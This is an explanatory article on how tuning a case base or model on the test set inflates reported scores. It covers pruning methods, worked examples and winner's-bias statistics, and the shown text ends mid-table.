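# Tuning a case base or model on the test set: how the score is inflated and how held-out data prevents it

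## What does it mean to tune on the test set?

Tuning on the test set, or test-tuning, means choosing among versions of a system by their scores on a set of test questions, then reporting the best score as the system's performance. That score tends to be too high, because the winning version usually owes part of its lead to luck with those questions. The practice is common despite textbook advice against it, and it can affect any system that people improve by trial and error. Systems that answer new questions by looking up solved ones are a simple example, because their makers can produce a new version just by deleting a few solved questions.

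### Answering from past cases

The lookup approach is called case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient with similar symptoms from two weeks earlier, and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment to decide what to do. A *case* is a stored problem together with its known answer, here the earlier patient's symptoms and diagnosis. The *case base* is the set of cases a system may look up, and a *query* is a problem put to the system. In an evaluation, the evaluator has the correct answer to every query and keeps it from the system.

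*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes the standard four-step cycle for systems built on language models. The system retrieves similar cases, reuses what they contain, revises the proposed solution to fit the new problem, and retains the new problem and its solution for later.

Nearest-neighbour classification is about the simplest kind of case-based system. Each case is a list of numbers (say age, temperature and pulse) with a class attached (flu or pneumonia). Given a query, the program computes its distance to every stored case and returns the class of the closest. A common variant returns the most frequent class among the *k* closest cases, so if *k* = 3 and the neighbours are labelled flu, flu and pneumonia, the answer is flu. Aamodt and Plaza would not call so bare a record a typical case. They expect a case to contain richer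 information and the system to be able to adapt an old answer to new circumstances. But the simple version is enough for discussing how to measure accuracy.

The maker can adjust most parts of such a system, including which cases stay in the case base. A mislabeled or very unusual case can pull nearby queries to the wrong class, so removing it may help. Removing cases is called *pruning*, and one way to do it is hill climbing, which makes one small change at a time and keeps the change only if the score improves. Even 100 cases have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰, so the maker will never run out of versions to try.

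The maker can also adjust the similarity measure. Hatalis and colleagues write it as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … , where each s is the similarity between the query and a case on one feature and each w is that feature's weight. Increasing the weight on temperature gives some queries different neighbours and therefore different answers. The maker can set how many cases the system retrieves too, either directly, as with *k*, or through a similarity threshold.

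When a language model produces the answer, the prompt can also be tuned. According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), most existing systems of this kind use past cases mainly as examples in the model's context, the text it reads before answering. The order of those examples and the wording of the instructions around them can change the result.

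### What each set of data may influence

The maker of a system normally has a limited number of solved problems and has to divide them. The *case pool* is all the cases available before any are removed. The case base is drawn from this pool, and a pruned case base is a subset of it. Cases in the pool may influence the system's answers directly, because the system looks them up.

The *tuning set* is a separate batch of solved problems that the maker puts to the system as queries. The maker uses the scores to choose which cases to drop, which weights to use and what value of *k* to set. Papers also call the tuning set a validation set, development set or search set. It may influence the system's design as much as the maker likes.

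The *test set* is the data used to compute the reported score, and for that score to be unbiased, the test set must not influence any choice. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* apply this rule even to preprocessing. Many programs start by subtracting an average from every input, and the notes require that average to come from the training data.

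Suppose a clinic has 1,200 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and puts 1,000 in the case pool, 100 in the tuning set and 100 in the test set. The staff try twenty versions on the tuning set, and the best gets 81% right. They then run that version once on the test set and it gets 76%, which is the figure they should publish.

Data kept away from some stage of the work is called *held-out data*. The tuning patients are held out from the case base, and the test patients from both the case base and the tuning.

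### Why the winner's score is too high

*True accuracy* is the share of correct answers a system would give on all queries of the kind it will face. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require testing the system on every such query. A *test score* estimates true accuracy as the share of correct answers on a sample of *n* queries.

If a system was fixed before anyone looked at the test data, its test score is an *unbiased* estimate of its true accuracy. Each randomly drawn query has a chance of being answered correctly equal to the true accuracy, so the scores over many possible test sets would average out to that accuracy. A single score can still be too high or too low by chance. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the standard deviation of the score on *n* queries as at most √(0.25/*n*), which is at most five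 percentage points for 100 queries and one point for 2,500.

The bias appears once somebody picks the best-scoring version. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching handout, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A researcher compares an existing method A with a new method B on 100 test items, each with two possible answers. A gets 68% and B gets 64%. The researcher changes a setting and B drops to 62%. After eight experiments B reaches 77%, and the researcher stops and reports a large improvement.

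Suppose that both methods reliably get 40% of items right and do no better than a coin flip on the other 60%. Both then have a true accuracy of 70%, and changing method B's settings only flips the coins again. If 40 of the 100 test items are the reliable kind, a single try reaches 77% or more about one time in twenty, and at least one try in eight does so about one time in three. The best of eight tries averages about 75.5%, although the method's true accuracy is still 70%.

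Every test score is true accuracy plus a luck term that averages zero. Choosing the version with the highest score favours versions that were lucky. On fresh queries, the winner's true accuracy is unchanged but its luck again averages zero, so its score tends to fall. *Inflation* is the amount by which a reported score exceeds true accuracy because of this selection. It differs from the ordinary error of a single test, which can go in either direction and averages zero.

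Inflation can sit on top of a real improvement. Some of the versions a maker tries may be better, and choosing by score does tend to find them. The trouble is that a rise from 64% to 77% on the same 100 items could be all improvement, all luck or any mixture, and the score alone cannot separate them. A fresh set of queries can. This is why a tuning set solves the problem: the winner's score on the tuning set is inflated, but nobody reports it, and by the time the system meets the test set it is a single fixed system again. (Where cases are too scarce for a separate tuning set, nested cross-validation repeats all the tuning inside each split of the data and serves the same purpose.)

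The Cambridge researcher let each score influence the next version instead of writing down all eight before testing any. *Generalization in Classification* treats this as a separate reason to distrust the scores. If someone designs a second model after seeing the first one's test score, the second model is no longer independent of the test data, even if they try only those two.

### Leaked answers, test-tuning and lopsided comparisons

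People often use "training on the test set" for several faults that have different sizes and different cures.

The crudest form of tuning on the test set is a leak, in which the test problems and their answers are in the case base or the training data. A nearest-neighbour system that holds the query as one of its own cases finds it at distance zero and returns the stored answer, so it scores close to 100% regardless of how well it handles new problems. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, produced this effect on purpose by training models on test data. The models reached 100% on two image benchmarks and between 98.9% and 100% on three language tasks. Leaks also happen by accident with language models, which are trained on huge web crawls that may include the test problems. Model builders then cannot tell whether the higher-scoring model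 is better or, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it, has "simply crammed better for the test."

Test-tuning uses each version's test score only to decide which version to keep, so no test answer enters the system. The resulting inflation is usually far smaller than the inflation from a leak, and it is harder to notice. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) quotes a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that separates "testing on the training data" from "training on the testing data". By the latter, Duda and Hart meant a long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on the same data, and they warned that it often "escapes attention until new test samples are obtained."

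Deleting every test problem from the case base repairs a leak but does not prevent test-tuning, because a developer can still pick the best of 500 pruned case bases by test score. Only queries that played no part in that choice will give an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance. The distinction between leakage and test-tuning blurs when submissions are unlimited, because someone could then work out the whole answer key by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

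Tuning on the test set also makes comparisons unfair. If one team tunes on the test set and another tunes on separate data, only the first team's score is inflated, which gives it an advantage. Fregonara and colleagues call such comparisons unfair. They are less concerned when every team tunes on the test set, since their experiments found that model rankings then barely change. That defence does not help much with pruning, where the usual comparison is between the full case base and the best pruned one. Say the full case base scores 74% and the best of 500 pruned versions scores 79% on the same queries. The full case base is one fixed system, so its score is unbiased, but the pruned version was chosen for its high score on those queries. The five-point gain is therefore the true gain plus all of the inflation in the pruned version's score.

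### How it happens without intent

Much tuning on the test set results from how organisers publish benchmarks. The organisers of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, withhold the answers to the test questions and score submissions on their own server. They publish the answers to a development split, which was meant for tuning. Researchers who want a score without using the server also report results on the development split, so they tune and report on the same questions. ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, has the same arrangement, and its public validation split has become a substitute test set.

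Fregonara and colleagues found this in some of the field's best-known work. For the language model BERT, Google's researchers searched over settings and chose the model that did best on the development split. The RoBERTa code keeps only the saved copy with the highest validation accuracy and reports results on that same split. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, checks ImageNet's validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best copy. Several other projects label results from the validation split as "test". None of this looks like an attempt to deceive. Fregonara and colleagues guess that, because models are now so expensive to train, researchers assume it is reasonable to compare one test-tuned model with another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* warns against the practice, but its *Generalization* section admits that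 the accuracies reported throughout the book are really validation accuracies, because the experiments have no true test set.

People also start tuning on the test set gradually, without meaning to. The Edinburgh notes describe a researcher who does everything properly until a disappointing final test score, then thinks of something that should have been different, changes it and tests again, and then does the same with another idea. No single test seems to matter. Greg Park, a competitor on the contest site Kaggle, made this mistake despite knowing about overfitting. Park climbed to second place on the public leaderboard, then fell below one of the supplied baselines when Kaggle ranked the entries on a second, hidden test set.

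Makers of case bases have an added reason to tune on the test set, because the system cannot look up any solved problem that is set aside for testing. With only a few hundred cases, they may be tempted to keep them all in the pool, score each one as a query against the others, prune the pool until the score stops rising, and publish the final score. That score comes from the same cases used to choose the pruned version, even though no query was ever matched with its own stored answer.

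## How does removing cases by search raise the score?

People pruned case bases to save memory and speed up answers long before anyone did it to raise a benchmark score. Wilson and Martinez (2000), in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, give a second reason, which is to remove mislabelled and highly unusual cases. The same deletions may therefore make a system both faster and better, but they can also remove a case that the system needs.

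### The older pruning rules

Peter Hart published one of the earliest pruning methods, *condensing*, in 1968, five years before his textbook with Richard Duda warned against "training on the testing data". Condensing starts with one random case per class, then goes through the pool and adds every case that the current case base misclassifies, until it classifies them all correctly. This keeps cases near the border between classes and drops most of those deep inside a class. It also keeps most mislabelled cases, because their neighbours misclassify them. Dennis Wilson's 1972 *editing* rule does nearly the opposite. It deletes any case whose label disagrees with the majority of its three nearest neighbours, which removes noise but leaves the interior of each class intact.

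The DROP algorithms of Wilson and Martinez (a different Wilson) start from the whole pool. They delete a case if at least as many of the cases that had it as a neighbour would be classified correctly without it. DROP3, one of the five versions, first runs a noise filter much like Wilson's editing.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, focused on competence, the range of problems a system can solve. Their policy first deletes cases that a neighbour can replace and leaves until last the "pivotal" cases that no other case can replace. They tested it with 160 problems on a house-valuation system limited to 75 cases. Competence stayed at 100% under their policy, but fell to 86% under random deletion and to 80% under a policy that deleted the cases contributing least to speed.

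Each of these methods follows a fixed rule instead of comparing many finished case bases and keeping the one that scores best. But Jalali and Leake (2014) note in *Adaptation-Guided Case Base Maintenance* that condensing gives different results for different orders of the cases, and that much later research went into finding a good order. Someone who tries several orders and compares the results is using the rule as part of a search.

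### Pruning as a search through subsets

*On the Generalization Capabilities of Sharp Minima in Case-Based Reasoning* (Gabel and Godehardt, 2019) describes all pruning as search. A pruned case base can be any non-empty subset of the case pool T. Each case is either kept or removed, so there are 2^|T| − 1 such subsets, where |T| is the number of cases in the pool. Any pruning method examines a tiny fraction of them and returns one.

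The smallest move in this space, which Gabel and Godehardt call the case editing operator, removes a case c from a case base S if S contains it and adds c if S does not. With a pool of 50 cases, every case base therefore has 50 neighbours one move away, and a program can get from any case base to any other in a series of these moves.

To decide which moves are good, the program needs a score. Gabel and Godehardt use the leave-one-out error:

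E(S) = (number of cases in T that S answers wrongly) / |T|

The program uses each case in the pool in turn as the query. If the query is in S, the program leaves it out when looking for neighbours and so cannot retrieve the query's own stored answer.

The more usual version of this measure uses only the members of S as queries. That is a bad idea during pruning, because deleting a case also deletes a query, and the score can rise just because a hard query is gone. DROP1 works this way, while DROP2 checks the effect of each deletion on the whole original pool. In Wilson and Martinez's tests on unseen queries from 31 datasets, DROP1 averaged 72.7% and DROP2 averaged 81.1%. DROP2 also deletes cases in a different order, so the choice of queries may not explain the whole gap.

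Gabel and Godehardt then build two kinds of hill climber:

- The *first-improvement* climber goes through the pool, makes the first single-case change that lowers the error, and starts again from the top.
- The *maximum-improvement* climber tries every single-case change, makes the one that lowers the error most, and then does another full sweep.

Both start from an empty case base, so they mostly add cases, but they can also remove a case they added earlier. Each has a strict version, which requires the error to fall, and a looser version, which also adds a case when the error stays the same. A hill climber that starts from the full pool and deletes cases works on the same principle.

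All of these climbers stop at a *local optimum*, a case base that no single change can improve, though changing two cases at once might. Suppose two mislabelled cases have nearly identical features. Deleting either one leaves the other to give the same wrong answers, so the score doesn't change, and a strict climber that starts from the full pool keeps both.

### Why the score goes up

With one nearest neighbour, deleting a case affects only the queries that had it as their nearest case. Each of those queries then gets its answer from the next-closest case, and the score rises if more answers become right than become wrong. A deletion usually affects very few queries. With 100 cases and 100 queries, each case is the nearest neighbour of one query on average, so the decision to keep or delete a case often depends on one or two answers.

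Sometimes those answers are typical of the region around the case, so the deletion also helps with future queries. But the query may be odd, or its recorded answer wrong, and then the deletion removes a good case. The climber keeps both kinds of deletion because both raise the score. It also undoes every deletion that lowers the score, including good ones that lower it only because a guiding query is unusual or mislabelled. The score on the guiding queries therefore never falls, while true accuracy can rise or fall.

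In a small constructed example, cases lie on a line from 0 to 10. The true rule is that everything above 5 is + and everything below 5 is −, and queries are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The case base holds eight cases: 1−, 2−, 3+, 4−, 6+, 7+, 8− and 9+. The labels at 3 and 8 are wrong. The system gives each query the label of its nearest case, so it answers wrongly from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 7.5 to 8.5. It is right everywhere else, so its true accuracy is 80%.

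The test set has five queries, shown with their recorded answers: 1.2−, 2.8−, 4.4+, 6.2+ and 8.1+. The true rule gives − at 4.4, so the recorded answer there is wrong. The full case base gets 1.2 and 6.2 right and misses 2.8 and 8.1 because of the two bad cases. It correctly answers − at 4.4, but this is marked wrong, so its test score is 40%.

Now the maker hill-climbs on the test set, trying deletions from the left and starting over after each success. Deleting 1 or 2 changes nothing. Deleting 3 makes 2 the nearest case to the query at 2.8, and 2 gives the correct answer. On the next pass, deleting 4 makes 6 the nearest case to the query at 4.4, and its answer, +, matches the odd label. But 4 was a good case, and deleting it moves the border between − and + from 5 down to 4, so the system now gets everything between 4 and 5 wrong. On the last pass, the maker deletes 8.

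| Cases deleted | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 and 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3, 4 and 8 | 100% | 90% |

The test score rose by 60 points and true accuracy rose by 10. Some of the gain was real, since the search removed both bad cases. But in the step shown in the middle row, the test score rose by 20 points while true accuracy fell by 10.

Suppose the maker had instead run the search on five separate queries: 0.6−, 3.2−, 4.7−, 7.6+ and 9.4+. The full case base scores 60% on these. Deleting 3 raises the score to 80%. Deleting 4 would now make the answer at 4.7 wrong, so 4 stays. Deleting 8 raises the score to 100% and leaves the border at 5, the correct position. This system's true accuracy is 100%, but it scores 80% on the test set because it still answers − at 4.4.

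So the system with 90% true accuracy has a published score of 100%, while the one with 100% true accuracy has a published score of 80%, and anyone comparing the two scores would pick the worse system.

The separate tuning queries gave a perfect result partly by luck. If one of their labels had been odd, the climber could have deleted a good case to fit it, as it did on the test set, because a tuning set doesn't protect the case base from noise in its own queries. The 80% is an unbiased estimate that happened to come out low, since one odd label among only five test queries lowers the score by 20 points.

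Wilson's editing rule does well here without any queries. With three neighbours, it deletes cases 3, 4, 6 and 8, which puts the border at 4.5 and gives a true accuracy of 95% and a test-set score of 80%.

### A search that used the test answers

Real projects do this too. *Extreme Prototype Reduction for k-Nearest Neighbour Classification via a Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2026) describes using a genetic algorithm to pick a handful of cases per class from a pool. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines and alters the better ones in each generation. Here each candidate was a small case base, and most runs used 20 candidates over 20 generations, scoring about 400 case bases per run.

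The researchers describe their test set as strictly held out and say the search did not use it. But several times, including in the abstract, they define a candidate's fitness, the score that guides the search, as the number of test queries it answers correctly. If the program used this definition, the reported accuracies are the winning scores of a search on the test set.

One of their experiments allows a check. They drew 1,500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, centred at (0, 0) and (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1, and used 500 as the pool and 1,000 as the test set. The chosen ten cases averaged 93.4% over 30 splits, compared with 88.9% for one nearest neighbour with all 500 cases and 91.2% for three nearest neighbours.

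The clouds overlap, so even the best possible rule, which assigns each point to the nearer centre, has a true accuracy of only about 92.1%. The ten cases can't have a higher true accuracy, so at least 1.3 points of their 93.4% must be luck. Some of that luck may come from the data, because all 30 runs split the same 1,500 points, and an easy draw would help every method. But if 88.9% is about right for the full pool, pruning really gained at most a little over three points, not the reported four and a half.

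The same project reports 97.0% against 93.1% on a breast cancer dataset and 98.9% against 92.3% on a wine dataset, again comparing the chosen cases with one nearest neighbour on the full pool. The highest achievable accuracy on these datasets isn't known, so one can't tell from the published figures how much of each gap is real. On the breast cancer data, the pruned version did at least as well as the full pool in all 30 runs. This could reflect robustness, but it's also what one would expect if each run kept whichever candidate had done best on that run's test queries.

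### Skalak's random mutation hill climbing

People have used hill climbing to choose cases since at least 1994, when Skalak published *Prototype and Feature Selection by Sampling and Random Mutation Hill Climbing Algorithms*. "Prototypes" are the cases that a nearest-neighbour program keeps. The developer fixes their number in advance, and the program starts with a random set of that size. At each step it swaps one randomly chosen member for a randomly chosen case outside the set, and keeps the swap only if the score strictly improves. Skalak used 100 steps. The set stays the same size throughout, whereas Gabel and Godehardt's climbers change the size of the case base as they go.

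Skalak also tried simply drawing sets of cases at random and keeping the set that scored best. On four datasets, a set of three or four cases matched or beat a nearest-neighbour program that stored roughly 10 to 200 times as much.

A result like that should make a reader ask which queries were used to compute the score. According to Wilson and Martinez, the hill climber kept a swap if it improved classification of the training set, meaning the case pool. In the random-sampling method described in Skalak's doctoral thesis, *Prototype Selection for Composite Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (1997), the fitness of a set of cases is its leave-one-out accuracy on the training set, and the search has no access to test accuracy. The final figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the program chooses its cases from nine tenths of the data and classifies the remaining tenth. So the choice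 of cases, at least, was not tuned on the test data.

In the thesis, Skalak also recorded the test accuracy at each step, only to examine the search afterwards. In one run on breast cancer data, the program drew 1,000 random pairs of cases, one case from each class. The best training score climbed in eight steps from 43.4% to 73.7%. The matching test scores were 53.4%, 77.6%, 75.9%, 70.7%, 75.9%, 75.9%, 79.3%, 75.9% and 79.3%. Only two of the eight improvements in training score took the test score to a new high. The percentages fit a test set of 58 patients, so the late dip from 79.3% to 75.9% amounts to two people, and a single run doesn't prove much by itself.

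Skalak also repeated the exercise on 13 datasets and averaged each one over 100 random orderings of the samples, which makes the results more convincing. On many datasets, average test accuracy stopped rising or began to fall after a few hundred samples, although the training score of the chosen set could not fall. On four datasets, test accuracy rose quickly and then dropped sharply. Skalak took the falls as evidence of overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new queries. The systems were extremely simple, with one stored case per class, but choosing among enough of them still caused overfitting.

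Skalak also compared the pruned systems with the full pool on the same held-out tenths. With one case per class and 100 samples, pruning was significantly more accurate on three of the 13 datasets, significantly less accurate on four, and not significantly different on six. On a diabetes dataset, accuracy rose from 68.7% with the full pool to 73.9% with two cases. On a soybean disease dataset, it fell from 91.0% with the full pool to 65.8% with 19 cases.

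### Gabel and Godehardt's experiment

Gabel and Godehardt tested their climbers on 21 classification datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. For each dataset they drew a random pool of 50 or 100 cases, let each method prune it, and measured the error on test cases outside the pool. They repeated this 500 times for each dataset and pool size, always with one nearest neighbour. The table gives averages over the 21 datasets and leaves out two methods related to Hart's condensing that did slightly worse than it.

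| Method | Test error, pool of 50 | Cases kept | Test error, pool of 100 | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's condensing | 31.1% | 45.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| DROP1 | 38.2% | 11.3% | 38.0% | 7.9% |
| DROP2 | 31.0% | 19.3% | 29.0% | 16.4% |
| First improvement, strict | 30.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% | 14.5% |
| First improvement, ties allowed | 28.9% | 54.5% | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Maximum improvement, strict | 30.5% | 13.4% | 27.6% | 8.5% |
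| Maximum improvement, ties allowed | 29.4% | 31.5% | 26.7% | 31.0% |

All four climbers beat the older methods on average at both pool sizes, and the strict maximum-improvement climber did so with about eight cases out of 100. Gabel and Godehardt name the looser maximum-improvement climber as the best on average, but in their figures the looser first-improvement climber is slightly ahead with a pool of 50 and level with a pool of 100. The first-improvement climber keeps far more cases, though, so the maximum-improvement one is arguably the better choice.

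These test errors don't have the fault in the constructed example, because the climbers didn't use the test queries. But the leave-one-out score that guided them is inflated, because each climber chose its final case base for having the highest score among the many it tried. A maximum-improvement climber that ends with 31 cases out of 100 has made at least 31 moves. It tries all 100 possible changes before each move and again in a final sweep that finds no improvement, so it scores at least 3,200 case bases.

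Gabel and Godehardt generated 1,000 random case bases per dataset, without any search, and compared leave-one-out error with test error. The two were fairly well correlated, averaging between 0.61 and 0.71 depending on the pool size and the number of neighbours (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none). Some of this correlation may come from differences in the size of the case bases. Leave-one-out error alone was of little use for predicting test error in the case bases that the pruning methods produced. That comparison is thin evidence because it covers only six methods, all at local optima. But the result is what one would expect, since search lowers leave-one-out error in every case base it returns, which leaves smaller differences in that error to predict from.

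A second proposed measure, *sharpness*, is the square root of the average squared change in leave-one-out error across all possible single-case changes to a case base. If no change affects the error, sharpness is zero. If adding or removing one particular case changes the score a lot, sharpness is high, and a good score may depend heavily on a few lucky cases.

On the random case bases, sharpness predicted test error about as well as the leave-one-out error did. Adding the two raised the correlation with test error by between 0.01 and 0.07. Sharpness might help in choosing between two case bases with equal scores. It can't replace fresh queries, because it is computed from the same pool that guided the search, and a climber that minimised it would start to overfit the pool through that measure too.

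### Whether pruning beats keeping everything

Gabel and Godehardt's table has no column for the unpruned pool, so it shows that hill climbing beats several other ways of pruning but can't show that pruning beats keeping every case. A reader can see that a case base pruned by hill climbing has 26.7% test error, but not whether the original 100 cases would have had 25% or 30%.

Wilson and Martinez compared pruning with keeping every case, using ten-fold cross-validation on 31 datasets with three nearest neighbours. They pruned using only the nine tenths of the data that formed the pool in each fold. Keeping every case gave an average accuracy of 82.1%. DROP3 gave 81.1% while keeping 14.3% of the cases, and none of the five DROP versions matched the full pool on average. DROP3 is an excellent choice for anyone who wants speed, but deleting cases did not raise accuracy across the board.

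Jalali and Leake got similar results when predicting numbers, such as car prices and house values. They tuned every method's settings by hill climbing on the training data alone and tested on held-out folds, which shows that hill climbing doesn't inflate the reported score if it doesn't use the test queries. Their own pruning method lost much less accuracy than random deletion. Still, its average error in the four domains was 8% to 27% lower with the full case base than with the smallest one they tried.

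The effect of pruning varied widely between datasets. DROP3 was more accurate than the full pool on 14 of Wilson and Martinez's 31 datasets, with a statistically significant difference on five of them, and less accurate on 17, with a statistically significant difference on ten. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 70.1% on a dataset about colic in horses and fell from 96.6% to 89.6% on one about recognising spoken vowels. Pruning can therefore produce large real gains on some data, but a maker can't tell from the averages whether theirs is that kind. To find out, the maker has to try it, repeating the whole pruning inside each fold.

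## How far can the score rise when the system has not improved?

Hill climbing on the test queries can improve a case base, but it also favors versions that score well by luck. If the system does not improve at all, the rise in the score depends on how many test queries there are, how many versions the maker compares, how alike those versions are, and whether earlier scores influence later versions. With 100 queries, picking the best of 30 unrelated and equally good versions adds about nine points on average. In the worst case, someone who learns from every score can reach 100% on the test set without knowing anything about the problem.

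### The best of 30 equal versions

Suppose a developer tries *k* versions of a system (in earlier sections *k* was the number of neighbours), all with the same true accuracy *p*. Any difference between their test scores is then due to chance, and the amount by which the highest score exceeds *p* is inflation.

The typical size of the luck in one score is its standard error, SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of test queries. If *p* is 70% and *n* is 100, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. A score is an average of many right-or-wrong answers, so it roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve:

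score = *p* + SE × *z*

Here *z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Since *p* and SE are the same for every version, the version with the largest *z* wins. Its average score is therefore

*p* + SE × *m*ₖ

where *m*ₖ is the average value of the largest of *k* independent draws. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same rule for a group of evaluators who all judge one item, when the highest judgment wins. The winner overestimates by the standard deviation of the noise times *m*ₖ.

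A single draw falls below 2 with a probability of 97.7%, so all 30 draws fall below 2 with a probability of 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. The best of 30 scores therefore has about a 50% chance of being more than two standard errors above the true score. The average of the largest draw, *m*₃₀, is 2.04, so with a standard error of 4.6 points the best score is inflated by an average of 4.6 × 2.04 = 9.4 points. If a maker tests 30 versions that each have a true accuracy of 70% and publishes the best score, that score will be 79.4% on average. With 1,000 queries, the standard error falls to 1.45 points and the average inflation to 3.0 points.

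| Versions tried | *m*ₖ | Inflation, 100 queries | Inflation, 1,000 queries | Inflation, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The first few versions tried cause most of the inflation. With 100 queries, cutting the number of versions from 30 to 15 lowers the inflation only from 9.4 points to 8.0, while going from 30 to 1,000 raises it by about 60%. Adding queries reduces the inflation much more, since a hundred times as many queries cut it to a tenth.

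The same rule explains the Cambridge example, in which eight tries at a method with 70% true accuracy gave a best score of about 75.5%. Only 60 of the 100 items were coin flips, so the standard deviation was 3.9 points. Multiplying that by *m*₈, which is 1.42, gives the rise of 5.5 points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two systems with identical true performance, one of which gets more tries. Reporting the best score on the data that picked the winner inflated this system's result by 1.5 points after three tries and by 4.0 points after 50. The ratio of these increases is 2.7, the same as *m*₅₀/*m*₃, so this simulation also follows the rule closely. A team with 50 tries would therefore beat an equally good team with three tries by about 2.5 points, just because it searched more.

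Real versions usually differ in quality, which lowers the inflation. Suppose the true accuracies of the 30 versions vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the standard deviation due to chance in a 100-query score. Half of the variance in the scores then comes from real differences in accuracy. *Decision System Engineering* calls this share the *reliability* of the scores. On average, the winner scores about 83.2% and has a true accuracy of about 76.6%. It is therefore 6.6 points better than the average version, and its score is another 6.6 points too high.

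The normal curve is an approximation. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves a limit for independent scores that holds whatever the shape of their noise. If all *k* versions have the same standard error, the average inflation cannot exceed √((*k* − 1)/2) standard errors, which is 3.8 for 30 versions. In the paper's experiments with real scores, though, the normal curve mostly overestimated the inflation. The actual inflation was typically 60% of the prediction when the maker had 16 queries in total, and 96% with 1,024.

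### Why similar versions inflate less

The 9.4-point figure applies when the 30 versions have unrelated luck. In practice the maker scores them all on the same queries, and an easy batch raises every score. That shared luck does not affect which version scores highest, so picking the best version inflates the score only through the luck that differs between versions.

Let *d* be the share of queries on which exactly one of two versions is right. If the two are equally accurate, each such query is equally likely to favour either one, and the difference between their scores on *n* queries has a standard deviation of √(*d*/*n*). For unrelated versions with 70% accuracy, *d* is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. When every pair of versions differs at the same rate *d*, picking the best of *k* versions inflates the score by roughly *m*ₖ × √(*d*/(2*n*)), where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal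 draws. If *d* is 10% instead of 42%, the inflation from picking the best of 30 falls from 9.4 percentage points to 4.6 with 100 queries, and from 3.0 to 1.4 with 1,000.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this kind of similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. By the formula above, this similarity cuts the exploitable luck by a little over a third. The reduction was about the same for 20 models from an automatic search over network designs, which matched on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% expected by chance.

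In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% on 500 tasks, is 0.9 points too high. The rule would have predicted almost five points if the 173 models in the snapshot had been equally good and unrelated. The estimate is lower partly because the models are similar and partly because many of them are plainly worse than the leaders.

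Pruning produces very similar versions, since a deletion usually affects very few queries. With 100 cases, 100 queries and one nearest neighbour, the best single deletion might raise the score by a point or two. But a hill climber keeps deleting cases, so these small gains can add up.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 cases lie far apart and that each is the nearest case to exactly one test query. Deleting any of them changes whether the system answers that query correctly, but on future queries the deletion helps as often as it harms, so true accuracy stays the same. By chance, ten of the deletions correct a wrong answer and the other ten make a right answer wrong. The best single deletion raises the score by one point. The climber makes all ten deletions that correct an answer, which raises the score by ten points.

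The climber needed only 20 informative tests to do this, yet it found the best of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to combine the 20 deletions. A safe estimate of the possible inflation therefore has to count every case base the search could have returned, including those it never scored.

### Counting the possible prunings

The counting argument starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its true value. Take one system that the maker fixed before seeing the test data, and *n* independent queries. The probability that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

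2 exp(−2ε²*n*)

The next step is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. For *N* systems, the probability that any of the *N* scores is off by more than ε is at most 2*N* exp(−2ε²*n*). So (2017), in *Leaderboards*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, derives the bound in this way. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

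ε = √(ln(40*N*)/(2*n*))

With 95% confidence, every one of the *N* scores is within ε of the corresponding true accuracy.

A pool of 100 cases has *N* = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets, so ln(40*N*) is about 73. With 100 test queries, the ceiling ε is √(73/200), or about 60 points. That is too high to be useful, because a case base with a true accuracy of 40% could score 100% without exceeding it. With 10,000 queries, the ceiling is about 6 points.

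A developer can lower the ceiling by limiting the search in advance. If at most three of the 100 cases may be removed, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 possible case bases, and ln(40*N*) drops from 73 to 15.7. With 1,000 queries, this allows a gap of up to about 9 points.

| Possible case bases | Number | Ceiling, 100 queries | Ceiling, 1,000 queries | Ceiling, 10,000 queries |
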